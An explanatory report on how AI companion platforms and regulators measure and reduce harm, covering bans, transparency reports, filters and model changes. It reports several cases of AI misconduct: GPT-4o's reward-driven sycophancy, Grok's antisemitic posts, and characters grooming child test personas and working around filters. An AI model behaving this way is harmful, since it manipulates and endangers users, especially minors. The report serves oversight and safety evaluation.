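Competition between chatbot services makes it easy for users to move when one service restricts them. After Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025, teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and smaller developers went there to recruit them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) is based on interviews with four developers.

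Dennis Colley, who launched the service HereHaven in January 2026, said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. He said of people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks and kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he could promote it. Minh Luong said users from Character.AI communities came to his service, OpenCharacter, "almost immediately". He found his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers.

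These services can be riskier than the one users left. OpenCharacter let people connect models with their safety training removed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of services and found a popular character looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Many of the sites only asked users to tick a box to confirm their age. Campo could read every conversation on Seewa AI, although the site told users that their chats were encrypted.

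The interviews show that displacement happens but not how common it is. Seewa AI had almost 400 users and OpenCharacter had about 100,000, equal to 0.5% of the 20 million people who used Character.AI each month in 2024. The developers supplied these figures, and not all of their users came from Character.AI. Other Character.AI users moved to larger services with few restrictions, and nobody has published a count of them.

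Some teenagers stayed on Character.AI, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that it is easy to sign up with a false age. Others had already given up the habit after the platform became stricter. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), one user who once spent over ten hours a day on the site wrote that it "lost its spark" after restrictions such as a ban on violent content.

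Whether a ban reduces harm overall depends on how many people take each route. Let s be the share of affected conversations that continue on the same platform, m the share that move to other services, and k the rate of harm on those services divided by the rate on the original one. The remaining conversations stop. Harm after the ban, as a fraction of harm before it, is:

s + m × k

Suppose that 20% of the conversations continue under false ages and 40% move elsewhere. If the new services are equally harmful, total harm falls by 40%. If they are twice as harmful, it doesn't fall (0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1). A factor of two is plausible because Wei and colleagues found about that difference between the unsafety scores of the safest and least safe platforms they tested, though Character.AI was not necessarily at the safe end.

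The same formula applies to deleting a character, if the users who stay on the platform have equally harmful conversations with other characters.

López doubts that closing small services one at a time would change much. "You don't eliminate demand," she said. But demand can change, at least for a while. In 2017 and 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google ads telling people who searched for booters that using them was illegal. Earlier research summarized by Vu and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the ads stopped.

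## What do transparency reports measure, and what do they miss?

Unlike outside researchers, character platforms have a record of every conversation, user complaint and takedown date. They publish some of this data in transparency reports, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Most of these reports count what users flagged and what moderators removed. Hardly any give the share of conversations that contain harm, and none of those discussed here separates harm caused by a character's definition from harm caused by the underlying model.

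### What four companies told eSafety

In October 2025, eSafety sent notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and another companion service, Chub AI, asking what they had done from July to September to protect children. eSafety explains that such notices are enforceable through civil penalties. The table gives the main answers. The reports in the table came from users and others worldwide, and each company had confirmed them as breaches of its own terms of service. The last three rows show the share of models on which each company used tools such as classifiers or keyword lists.

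| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of pornography | 3,164 | 504 | No rule against it | 0 |
| Reports of child sexual exploitation and abuse | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Reports of self-harm material | 642 | 28 | No specific rule | 2 |
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Company's own models with checks on initial training data | 79% | 75% | Has none | Did no initial training |
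| Models with self-harm checks on prompts | 100% | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Models with self-harm checks on outputs | 89% | 22% | 0% | 17% or 83% |

Some low percentages look worse than they are. Chai had output checks on only 22% of its models, but two-thirds of its models were of kinds that don't need them, such as text-to-speech models. The remaining 11% needed checks and had none. Character.AI had output checks on every model that needed them. eSafety gives two conflicting figures for Nomi, and it isn't clear which is right.

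Character.AI's 37 safety staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. If the platform still had about 20 million monthly users, it had one moderator for every 1.25 million users. Nomi had seven employees and assigned none specifically to safety.

The companies also said where their models came from. About a third of Character.AI's were its own, 52% were commercial models that somebody had already fine-tuned, and 15% were fine-tuned models that volunteers had shared publicly. Chai owned 44% of its models and Nomi 17%. Chub AI used only models from volunteers and fine-tuned 56% of them further. A company that builds on someone else's model may not know what data went into it, but it can still fine-tune the model and filter its replies.

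Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all fine-tune on users' chats and said they screened that data with classifiers. Chub AI, which didn't use chats, looked for child abuse material in the fine-tuning data of only 11% of its fine-tuned models and didn't look for self-harm material in any of them.

All these percentages are shares of models, not conversations, so a model that writes nearly every reply counts the same as one that occasionally draws a picture. Nomi did not check some models' outputs for pornography, including those of its main proprietary model, so the unchecked share of conversations could be much larger than the unchecked share of models.

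The figures also don't show whether the checks work. eSafety asked for the error rate of each tool. Chub AI had no error rates, and Nomi had stopped recording the few it once had. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said its monitoring didn't produce an error rate but did measure prevalence, precision (the share of flagged items that really break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that get flagged). An outsider would need those numbers, but eSafety's summary doesn't include them. eSafety didn't verify any of the answers.

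### One report for every 3,750 users

Character.AI's confirmed reports in the three categories total 5,333 over three months. That is about one report for every 3,750 users, based on the 20 million monthly users that Lee and Joseph cite for October 2024.

This doesn't mean that one user in 3,750 came to harm. If each harmful conversation leads to at most one report, the number of confirmed reports is:

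R = H × q × c

The number of confirmed reports depends on how many harmful conversations occur, what share of them users report, and what share of those reports moderators confirm. Suppose moderators confirm half. If users report one harmful conversation in ten, 5,333 confirmed reports imply about 107,000 harmful conversations. If they report one in a thousand, the same count implies about 10.7 million. Character.AI hasn't published the share of harmful conversations that users report, and it would be hard to measure even from inside the company.

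The value of q is probably lowest for the harm Juneja and Lomidze found most often, in which a character warmly supports a dangerous plan. A user who wants to skip meals may be grateful for the encouragement. In the earlier example, Coach Brandt's user reported him, but many other users would not have.

The number of user reports also depends on how easy it is to make one. *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) describes field research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which concluded that ChatGPT fell short of basic expectations for reporting. Chai told eSafety that it had upgraded its reporting system after receiving the notice, so if its next count is higher, the upgrade may be the reason. The number of breaches also depends on each company's rules. Chub AI's terms didn't mention pornography, so no report of it could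 count as a breach.

A survey avoids some of these problems because it also reaches people who never file a report. eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. Of those who had used an AI companion or assistant, 3% said that one had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. This suggests that a count of reports can miss a lot, although the figure isn't comparable with Character.AI's reports because it covers any past use and most of these children had used only general assistants.

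The number of user reports also doesn't measure how many characters were removed. Ten people can report the same character, and a report can concern a single image or message. Character.AI and Chai said they removed the content and banned the account when users reported images in these categories. A classifier can also remove a character that nobody has reported. eSafety's summary doesn't specify how many of the 5,333 reports concerned characters or how many characters the company deleted.

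### Removals and prevalence

Unlike prevalence, a removal count doesn't measure violations as a share of all conversations or views, so the same count could mean that a platform has become cleaner or that more people are breaking its rules.

Facebook's fake accounts are a good example because its owner, Meta, publishes both numbers. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from Meta (2026), and those for the first half come from an earlier Meta report.

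| Quarter | Fake accounts acted on | Estimated fake share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
| Q2 2025 | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| Q3 2025 | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| Q4 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

Removals fell by 31% between the first and second quarters and rose by 59% between the third and fourth, yet the fake share rose both times. The switch from monthly to daily users makes the two halves of the year hard to compare, but within each half, readers could not infer the remaining fake share from the number of removals.

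Meta told a British parliamentary committee in a letter that its automated systems had found 99.9% of the fourth quarter's fake accounts before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta caught, so 5% of all accounts could still be fake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the removal figures leave out blocked sign-ups but include many accounts that Meta found within minutes of their creation. Such an account adds as much to the count as one that deceived people for a year, and the count also includes harmless accounts, such as a personal profile for a dog.

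The earlier model of removal and replacement shows how harm can fall without a lasting change in the number of removals. In that model, people published 100 rule-breaking characters a day, moderators removed as many, and 1,000 were up at any time. If moderators remove each character twice as fast, only 500 are up at any time, and the harm from these characters halves. Yet after a brief spike, moderators still remove 100 a day, because they can't keep removing more than people publish.

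Ordinary posts show the same pattern. In early 2025, Meta stopped searching proactively for less severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) records fewer removals across a range of policies but largely unchanged prevalence. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook, for example, rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Removals fell partly because Meta made fewer mistakes. It had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 were wrong.

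Meta estimates prevalence by having reviewers label a sample of content, so a change in labelling can look like a change in harm. Nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because Meta had improved its reviewers' training, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Violent content on Facebook also rose, to 0.20–0.21% by the second quarter of 2026, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes to real-world events.

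#### Measuring prevalence on a character platform

A character platform could estimate prevalence from a random sample of conversations. In the earlier example, halving the harm rate of ordinary characters became a better choice than removing rule-breaking ones twice as fast once the ordinary rate passed 0.32%. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% and reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations with ordinary characters. The 95% margin of error is:

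1.96 × √(0.005 × 0.995 / 10,000) ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The estimate would then typically run from 0.36% to 0.64%, enough to settle the question.

Reading 10,000 private chats is intrusive, so a company might prefer to use a classifier. The missing error rates then become a serious problem. If p is the true prevalence, the share of conversations that the classifier flags is:

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

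Here s is the share of harmful conversations it catches and f is the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. With p at 0.3%, s at 90% and f at 1%, it flags about 1.3% of conversations, more than four times the true rate. A company that knows s and f can correct for this:

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Chub AI and Nomi couldn't have made this correction, because they had no current error rates for their tools.

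### Reports under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law on how online services deal with illegal and harmful content. It requires many services to publish regular reports on their moderation, with the figures in standard spreadsheets. The reports cover government orders, notices from users, action the company took on its own initiative, and complaints.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists GPTs among the services covered. GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people customize with written instructions, files and connections to other services, then publish in the GPT Store. As with most characters on Character.AI, the creator doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI sorts its moderation actions by type of violation, detection method and restriction applied. One piece of content can lead to several actions, such as a removal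 and a ban, so there are more actions than items. OpenAI also counts warnings to users as suspensions of service.

OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 lists what the company can do about a GPT that breaks its rules: keep it off the store's home page, remove it from the store, or block everyone except its creator from using it. All of these measures apply to the individual GPT rather than the model behind it. OpenAI also wrote that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, but that figure doesn't show how often the model makes mistakes.

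None of OpenAI's categories records whether a violation came from the GPT's instructions or from the model. Outside researchers have tried to find out. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) used keywords such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" to find GPTs likely to break one of three OpenAI rules. They sent each of 782 GPTs five direct requests tailored to its description. GPT-4o judged that 58.7% of the GPTs broke a rule in at least one reply. The rate was 98% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones.

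The researchers also compared the GPTs with the models they ran on, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They concluded that most violations came from the underlying models, and that customization tended to amplify the models' existing tendencies rather than create new ones. A company that removes only the offending GPTs would therefore leave the source of most violations in place.

The researchers searched for likely offenders, so the 58.7% doesn't estimate non-compliance across the whole store. They also counted a GPT as non-compliant after a single bad reply. If every GPT broke a rule in 16% of its replies, about 58% would be counted as non-compliant after five requests (1 − 0.84⁵). And breaking a rule isn't always harmful. OpenAI bans GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, although such companionship is a normal use of Character.AI. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues compared customized assistants with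 their underlying models, and OpenAI's categories don't include that comparison.

#### Meta, Character.AI and Anthropic

Under the Digital Services Act, Meta reports separately on the services that the EU has designated as very large. One such report, for April to September 2024, covers only Facebook, not the Meta apps where people chat with AI Studio's characters. Meta's enforcement report sorts its data by policy area, such as terrorism or drugs and firearms. If that report counts AI characters' replies at all, they would fall under the same headings as people's posts.

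Character.AI doesn't seem to have published a DSA report. Figueiredo and Brandstätter wrote in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (September 2025) that the law had so far left such chatbots in a "regulatory grey zone".

Claude.ai is a general assistant rather than a character platform, but Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) shows how the law treats training. It describes how the company trains Claude to avoid harmful replies, then notes that these protections apply to parts of the service outside the DSA's scope. It adds that the standard templates are "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". Elsewhere, Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That count does not measure how often Claude gives a harmful reply, just as Meta's removal counts do not measure how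 many fake accounts remain.

#### ChatGPT's new obligations

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it would apply the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot to face them (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). These rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature alone had about 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

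OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, the legal news service Out-Law reports. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains that the company will then have to assess the risks of its service every year. The DSA covers risks from a service's design, so an assessment could address the model's behavior as well as the removal of individual GPTs.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI might concentrate on search. Before the decision, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that custom GPTs give ChatGPT some features of an online platform, and that its risk assessment should cover both its search and platform features. They also noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use GPTs.

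### What a useful report would contain

A report could separate the character from the model by giving harm rates on a fixed test for a random sample of characters, before and after each change to the model. Suppose a platform retrains its model in May and deletes thousands of characters in the same month. It draws one random sample of characters in March and another in June, and tests both samples on both models. These figures are invented:

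| Sample | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| March characters | 30% | 21% |
| June characters | 28% | 19% |

The platform's overall rate fell from 30% to 19%. With the March characters held constant, the new model accounts for nine of the 11 percentage points. The other two come from characters being deleted and added. A conventional report would include only the number of characters deleted, so readers might credit the deletions with the whole improvement.

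The comparison doesn't need a huge sample, because each character serves as its own control. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 15 points, 400 characters give a margin of error of about 1.5 points (1.96 × 15 / √400).

For the results to be useful, the company would have to publish some details of the method:

- **How it chose the characters.** One sample should give every public character an equal chance. Another should weight them by number of conversations, since Wei and colleagues' outside test of 16 platforms found popular characters less safe on most of them.
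- **What the test contained.** It should include long conversations as well as single questions, because some harm appears only after several exchanges. Rodriguez and colleagues dropped their role-play and storytelling prompts partly because human judges barely agreed on which replies broke a rule. A company that trains for a known test can also improve its score without making the model safer, so an outside body should keep some questions secret.
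- **What else changed.** The system prompt and filters should stay the same while the model changes. A second run with the output filter off would show how much the filter was hiding.
- **How the model behaves with a neutral definition.** This gives a baseline for judging what the characters add.
- **How often the judge is wrong.** The same judge should score both models, with its error rates published alongside the results.

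The company should also publish how many rule-breaking characters appeared and how long each stayed up, to show whether takedowns were getting faster. A fixed test can't measure how common a problem is, so the report would also need an estimate from real conversations.

Companies already do parts of this. For example, Meta tests new model versions on random groups of users, and Character.AI told eSafety that it does prevalence testing.

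Outsiders can run a smaller version of this test, but slowly. When Rodriguez and colleagues built their system, OpenAI allowed paying users 50 messages every three hours. At that rate, sending five requests to each of 782 GPTs takes about ten days on one account. Outsiders also can't test the old model once the company has replaced it, so they have to run the first round before they know a change is coming.

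## What happened when companies changed the model, the filters or the rules of access?

A company can restore a model it has replaced, but outsiders can't. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and restored the previous version. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong.

### Withdrawing a flattering model

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, users' reactions and the company's monitoring had made the problem clear. Engineers changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they started to restore the old model, which took about 24 hours.

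The faulty version of GPT‑4o was in wide use for about four days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Deleting custom GPTs would not have helped, because ChatGPT flattered people even without custom instructions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

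A small shift in the balance between signals can reverse what training rewards. Suppose a reply's total score is:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂

Training scores each reply by adding the main signal and the users' rating, each multiplied by a weight. In this example, a flattering reply scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal and one point higher on the users' rating. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the flattering reply's total is 0.3 points lower, so training discourages flattery. With weights of 0.4 and 0.5, its total is 0.1 points higher, so training encourages flattery wherever the model faces the same choice. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

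OpenAI missed the problem because none of its required pre-release tests measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users. In a small trial, users liked the new version, as one would expect with a flattering model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how such models can exploit "quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the numbers and launched it. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

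OpenAI could roll back the update quickly because a better version already existed. A rollback wouldn't fix a tendency that every earlier version shares. Users probably also lost some improvements, since the update was also meant to make better use of memory and newer data. OpenAI did not publish flattery rates for the two versions, so it is unknown how much the rollback reduced flattery.

### Changing the system prompt

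OpenAI rolled out a new system prompt for ChatGPT before it restored the old model. It wrote that the prompt change was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it gave no separate measurement of the effect.

Two months later, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a more public failure. On 8 July 2025, its chatbot Grok, which answers people publicly on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted offensive posts one by one, but Grok could produce new ones faster than staff could remove them. The company then removed an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and Grok temporarily stopped giving written replies on X.

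xAI apologized on 12 July. It blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it copied extremist users. xAI removed the instructions and said that the underlying model was not at fault.

That explanation may understate the model's role. An instruction to be blunt doesn't mention Hitler, and a different model might have been blunt about something else. As with Coach Brandt, the instruction and the model's interpretation of it both contributed. Still, the faulty instruction applied to every reply, so changing it did more than deleting posts could.

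Within days of the fix, xAI had to change the prompt of its new model, Grok 4, because of two other problems. When people asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found jokes about the July posts and called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk thought.

### A separate model for teenagers

In December 2024, after two lawsuits and a lot of critical press, Character.AI announced a model for users under 18. It had developed separate versions for adults and teenagers over the previous month, according to OODA Loop's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* says the company built the teenagers' version to prevent romantic or suggestive conversations. Unlike a takedown, the new model applied to any character a teenager opened.

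Character.AI used the word "model" to cover several measures. Its guidelines, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, say that the under-18 model has additional, more conservative classifiers, and that teenagers can reach only a narrower set of characters. If teenagers' conversations became safer, an outsider couldn't tell whether the weights, the filters or the choice of characters was responsible.

#### The ParentsTogether test

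In 2025, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, the two child-safety groups mentioned earlier in connection with Disney's letter, tested what children's accounts received. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* describes how adult researchers played five children aged 12 to 15. They registered the accounts as minors' accounts and also stated the child's age in each chat, so the under-18 model should have been answering. (The 12-year-old used an account for a 13-year-old, the platform's minimum age.)

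For each child, the researchers picked ten characters that suited the child's interests and had at least 5,000 earlier interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes, then continued with the 26 that contributed ideas and asked questions. In about 50 hours, they counted 669 harmful replies, an average of one every four and a half minutes.

| Type of harm | Replies | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
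| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% | A 34-year-old art teacher told a 12-year-old that he had romantic feelings for her |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% | A superhero advised a lonely 14-year-old on hiding his phone at school so they could talk |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | 15% | A pirate suggested that a 13-year-old fake her own kidnapping |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% | A *Star Wars* character told a 13-year-old how to hide that she had stopped taking antidepressants |
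| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% | An internet personality helped a 15-year-old plan to humiliate a transgender classmate |

The filters worked some of the time. They stopped the art teacher character from starting a sexual encounter, but only after he had taken the girl to his office, closed the door and confessed his feelings. When the filters blocked a message in another chat, the character urged a 12-year-old to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. When the 13-year-old tried to write that she did "scratching", the site stopped her and offered a helpline. She then used "Blithe", internet slang for self-harm, and the Eeyore character replied that it sounded nice.

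In one case a filter may have made things worse. A therapist character asked a 13-year-old how old she was, and the site blocked her answer. The character later praised her plan to lie to her parents and visit a man she had met online. She had given her age earlier in the chat, so the model should have had that information anyway.

The rate of one harmful reply every four and a half minutes is not an estimate of what most teenagers saw. The short first conversations took 12.5 hours in total, so the researchers spent roughly three-quarters of their time with the 26 most forthcoming characters, and they sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. Their broad definition of harm included excessive praise, face stroking and failing to challenge a stereotype, as well as simulated sex. They didn't count the harmless replies, so nobody can work out what share of replies was harmful.

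A bigger problem for judging the under-18 model is that the test had no comparison group. The researchers did not repeat the conversations on adult accounts, and nobody had run them before December 2024, so we can't tell whether the new model reduced harm a great deal or hardly at all. But it was supposed to prevent romance with minors, and it often failed to do so in these conversations.

The failures also occurred with characters that had little in common. A homework helper refused to buy alcohol for a 14-year-old, then advised him on getting "gummies", apparently cannabis, and agreed to pose as a school friend so that his parents wouldn't worry. Nothing in a homework helper's definition would have given a moderator much reason to delete it. Its tendency to go along with the boy more likely came from the model.

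### A filter trained on companion conversations

A company that can't retrain its model can still check the replies. Liao and colleagues found that existing filters do this poorly for companion characters, and they used the failures from *CompanionSafe* to train a new filter, CompanionGuard.

The filter's training data came from conversations that a judge model had labelled unsafe. Each conversation up to and including the first reply that went wrong became an unsafe example, and the same conversation cut off one reply earlier became a safe one. This teaches the filter to find the point where a conversation turns harmful. The filter is a version of Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, fine-tuned on 16,846 of these examples, with another 857 kept for testing.

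The study gives accuracy and F1, a score that combines how many unsafe replies a filter catches with how many of its alarms are right. From these one can work out the actual counts. CompanionGuard's accuracy was 73.51%, so it made 227 mistakes in 857 examples. If C is the number of unsafe replies it caught, then:

F1 = 2C / (2C + 227) = 0.7746, so C = 390

The test contained 528 unsafe replies, so the filter missed 138. The other 89 mistakes were false alarms, which agrees with the false-alarm rate of 27.05% that the study reports. The same calculation works for other systems that judged the examples by the study's safety categories:

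| System | Unsafe replies caught (of 528) | Safe replies wrongly flagged (of 329) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 before the new training | 82 (16%) | 11 (3%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, an open safety model | 244 (46%) | 62 (19%) |
| CompanionGuard | 390 (74%) | 89 (27%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model used as a judge | 498 (94%) | 241 (73%) |

GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher F1 than CompanionGuard, but it flagged almost three-quarters of the safe replies. Its F1 was still high because most of the test examples were unsafe. On a real platform, where most replies are harmless, it would make conversation nearly impossible.

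CompanionGuard also did worse on conversations that real people had with companions. Judging from its scores on a set called CompanionHarm, it caught 133 of 420 unsafe examples (32%) and wrongly flagged 81 of 971 safe ones (8%). In a set of Replika chats that users had shared on Reddit, it caught between 42% and 54% of the unsafe ones.

Suppose a platform used the filter to block replies, and one reply in 200 was unsafe. At the CompanionHarm rates, the filter would block about 158 of the 500 unsafe replies in every 100,000, along with 8,300 harmless ones, or about one harmless reply in 12. The real rate of false alarms could be lower, because conversations that people save for researchers or post online may be harder to judge than everyday chat. A company could also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for blocking, but the filter would then catch even fewer unsafe replies.

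At these error rates, the filter seems better suited to choosing conversations for human review than to blocking replies. It was weakest where companion characters differ most from other chatbots. Its F1 was 86 for misinformation and 85 for substance abuse, but only 46 for manipulation and 24 for disregard of the user's feelings. Liao and colleagues did not test whether the filter makes live conversations safer. A judge model supplied the labels, so the filter may have learned some of that model's mistakes.

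### Ending open-ended chat for teenagers

On 29 October 2025, less than a year after introducing the under-18 model, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, Nolan reported, they could chat for two hours a day at first and then for less. The change affected about 10% of the platform's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

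The company said it acted because of questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A filter checks one reply at a time, but a teenager can become dependent on a character even if every reply passes. That harm comes from the hours spent and the attachment, so deleting the character or retraining the model to avoid forbidden subjects might not prevent it either.

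An age limit works only if the company knows who is under 18. Character.AI planned to use an in-house tool that analyzes users' chats and connected accounts, according to Futurism. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that the plan immediately raised questions about age verification. The tool may well misjudge more adults than minors. Suppose, hypothetically, that it misses 10% of minors and misjudges 2% of adults. If 2 million users are minors and 18 million are adults, it would let 200,000 minors through and shut out 360,000 adults.

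Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step". But she said the company hadn't dealt with the effect of suddenly cutting off young people who were emotionally dependent on characters, or with the design features that create such dependence in adults too. The interviews with developers of less restricted services showed that some teenagers moved to those services.

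The ban changed nothing for adults. The Character.AI characters that responded badly to simulated suicidal crises ran on a model the platform was using in 2026, well after the ban. No published study seems to have measured whether teenagers were better off afterwards.

### Meta's sequence of measures

Meta tried measures at every level within six months. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said those passages were a mistake and removed them. But editing a guideline doesn't change a model's weights, so the models needed further training before they would behave differently.

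Later that month, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of characters that posed as famous women. They often insisted they were the real people and made sexual advances. When reporters asked for intimate pictures, some produced realistic images of the celebrities in lingerie or the bath. A character based on a 16-year-old actor produced a shirtless picture of him.

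Users had made many of the celebrity characters, but a Meta product leader had made at least three. Her characters, including two of Taylor Swift, disappeared soon after Reuters started testing them. By then, people had interacted with them more than 10 million times. Meta deleted about a dozen of the celebrity characters shortly before the article came out. A Meta spokesman blamed the lingerie pictures on poor enforcement of the company's rules. Deleting those characters could not stop the image generator from making pictures of other celebrities.

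At the end of August, Meta announced broader steps that were already being rolled out. It was training its systems to avoid flirting with minors or discussing suicide and self-harm with them, Singh (2025) reported in *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report*. A spokeswoman told Engadget that the AI would direct teenagers to expert help instead, and that teenagers could use only a select group of characters "for now".

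In October, the company promised tools that would let parents switch off one-on-one chats with characters, see which topics their children discussed, or block specific characters (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). Parents who block specific characters do the same job as the platform's moderators, one character at a time, and with less information. By October, teenagers could use only characters focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies.

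Those tools were still in development on 23 January 2026, when Meta updated the October post to say that, in the coming weeks, it would stop teenagers worldwide from using any AI characters until a new version was ready. The pause also covered people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age-prediction technology classified as teenagers. Both groups could still use Meta's general AI assistant, and adults kept access to the characters.

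In July 2026, Meta added parental alerts and human review for Meta AI conversations in which a teenager may be at risk of self-harm, as Mangalam (2026) reported in *Meta AI will bring parents into the loop when teens mention self-harm*. In October, it let parents see the topics their children had raised in the Meta AI app over the previous seven days, but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

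Each step Meta took, from deletion to the January pause, covered more conversations than the one before it. Retraining may not have worked well enough, and legal pressure may also have contributed, but Meta said only that it was building a better version. Common Sense Media (2025), a group that reviews technology for families, tested Meta AI just before the retraining and found that it readily promoted suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Repeating the test a month later could have shown how much had changed, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

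Most of the measures also left out adults, so they would not have covered the 76-year-old man with cognitive problems whose death Reuters had reported earlier in August. A Meta chatbot had asked him to visit it in New York, and he had a fatal fall on the way.

### What users lost

In June 2024, Character.AI users complained that many characters had become dull and repetitive within days. One woman liked to choose between several versions of Astarion, a character from the game *Baldur's Gate*. She told 404 Media that the versions had lost their distinct personalities around 22 June (*‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’*).

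The company denied making any major changes but said some users might have seen a test. The complaints are weak evidence of what happened, since people who noticed nothing had no reason to post. But a change to the model or a service-wide setting would explain why characters by unrelated creators seemed to get worse at the same time.

Other users objected to the filters. One said that a character based on Juri Han, a fighter from the game *Street Fighter*, would no longer fight. Another enjoyed dark stories and sometimes closed the app when the filter kept interrupting. In 2023, the companion app Replika tightened its filters on erotic role-play, and many users went into crisis when companions they had known for months or years began to reject them.

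Character.AI's switch to PipSqueak 2 in 2026 brought a bigger reaction. A feedback thread started by company staff drew about 1,000 comments, almost all negative, according to 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’*. Users were also angry about advertisements, usage limits and age checks, so the new model wasn't the only cause. A safety team may therefore find that users resist a safer model if it arrives together with changes made to save money.

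A company can limit this damage by testing ordinary characters before it releases a new model. Alongside the unsafety score, it could measure how often a villain in a harmless story stays in character and how well people can tell two characters apart. A model that refuses to play any villain would score well on safety but badly on both of these measures.

### Can patching a model become as piecemeal as deleting characters?

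Harmful behavior can continue after a company changes its model or filters if each change covers only the behavior that caused the last scandal. Meta's August training covered flirtation, self-harm and suicide in conversations with minors. Character.AI's filter recognized "scratching" but not "Blithe". xAI corrected one set of instructions, then had to address how Grok answered questions about its surname.

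Good results on familiar tests can hide such gaps. GPT-5.6 Luna was the safest model overall in *CompanionSafe*, but it had an unsafe rate of 27% in the tests for infidelity, where a companion says or implies that it is involved with someone else. The five safest models averaged 9.5% for four kinds of relationship harm, including control and manipulation, and 6.4% for the other nine categories. Developers have spent years training models to refuse hate speech, but much less time on jealousy. Some people will want a story about an unfaithful lover, so not all of these failures need to be fixed.

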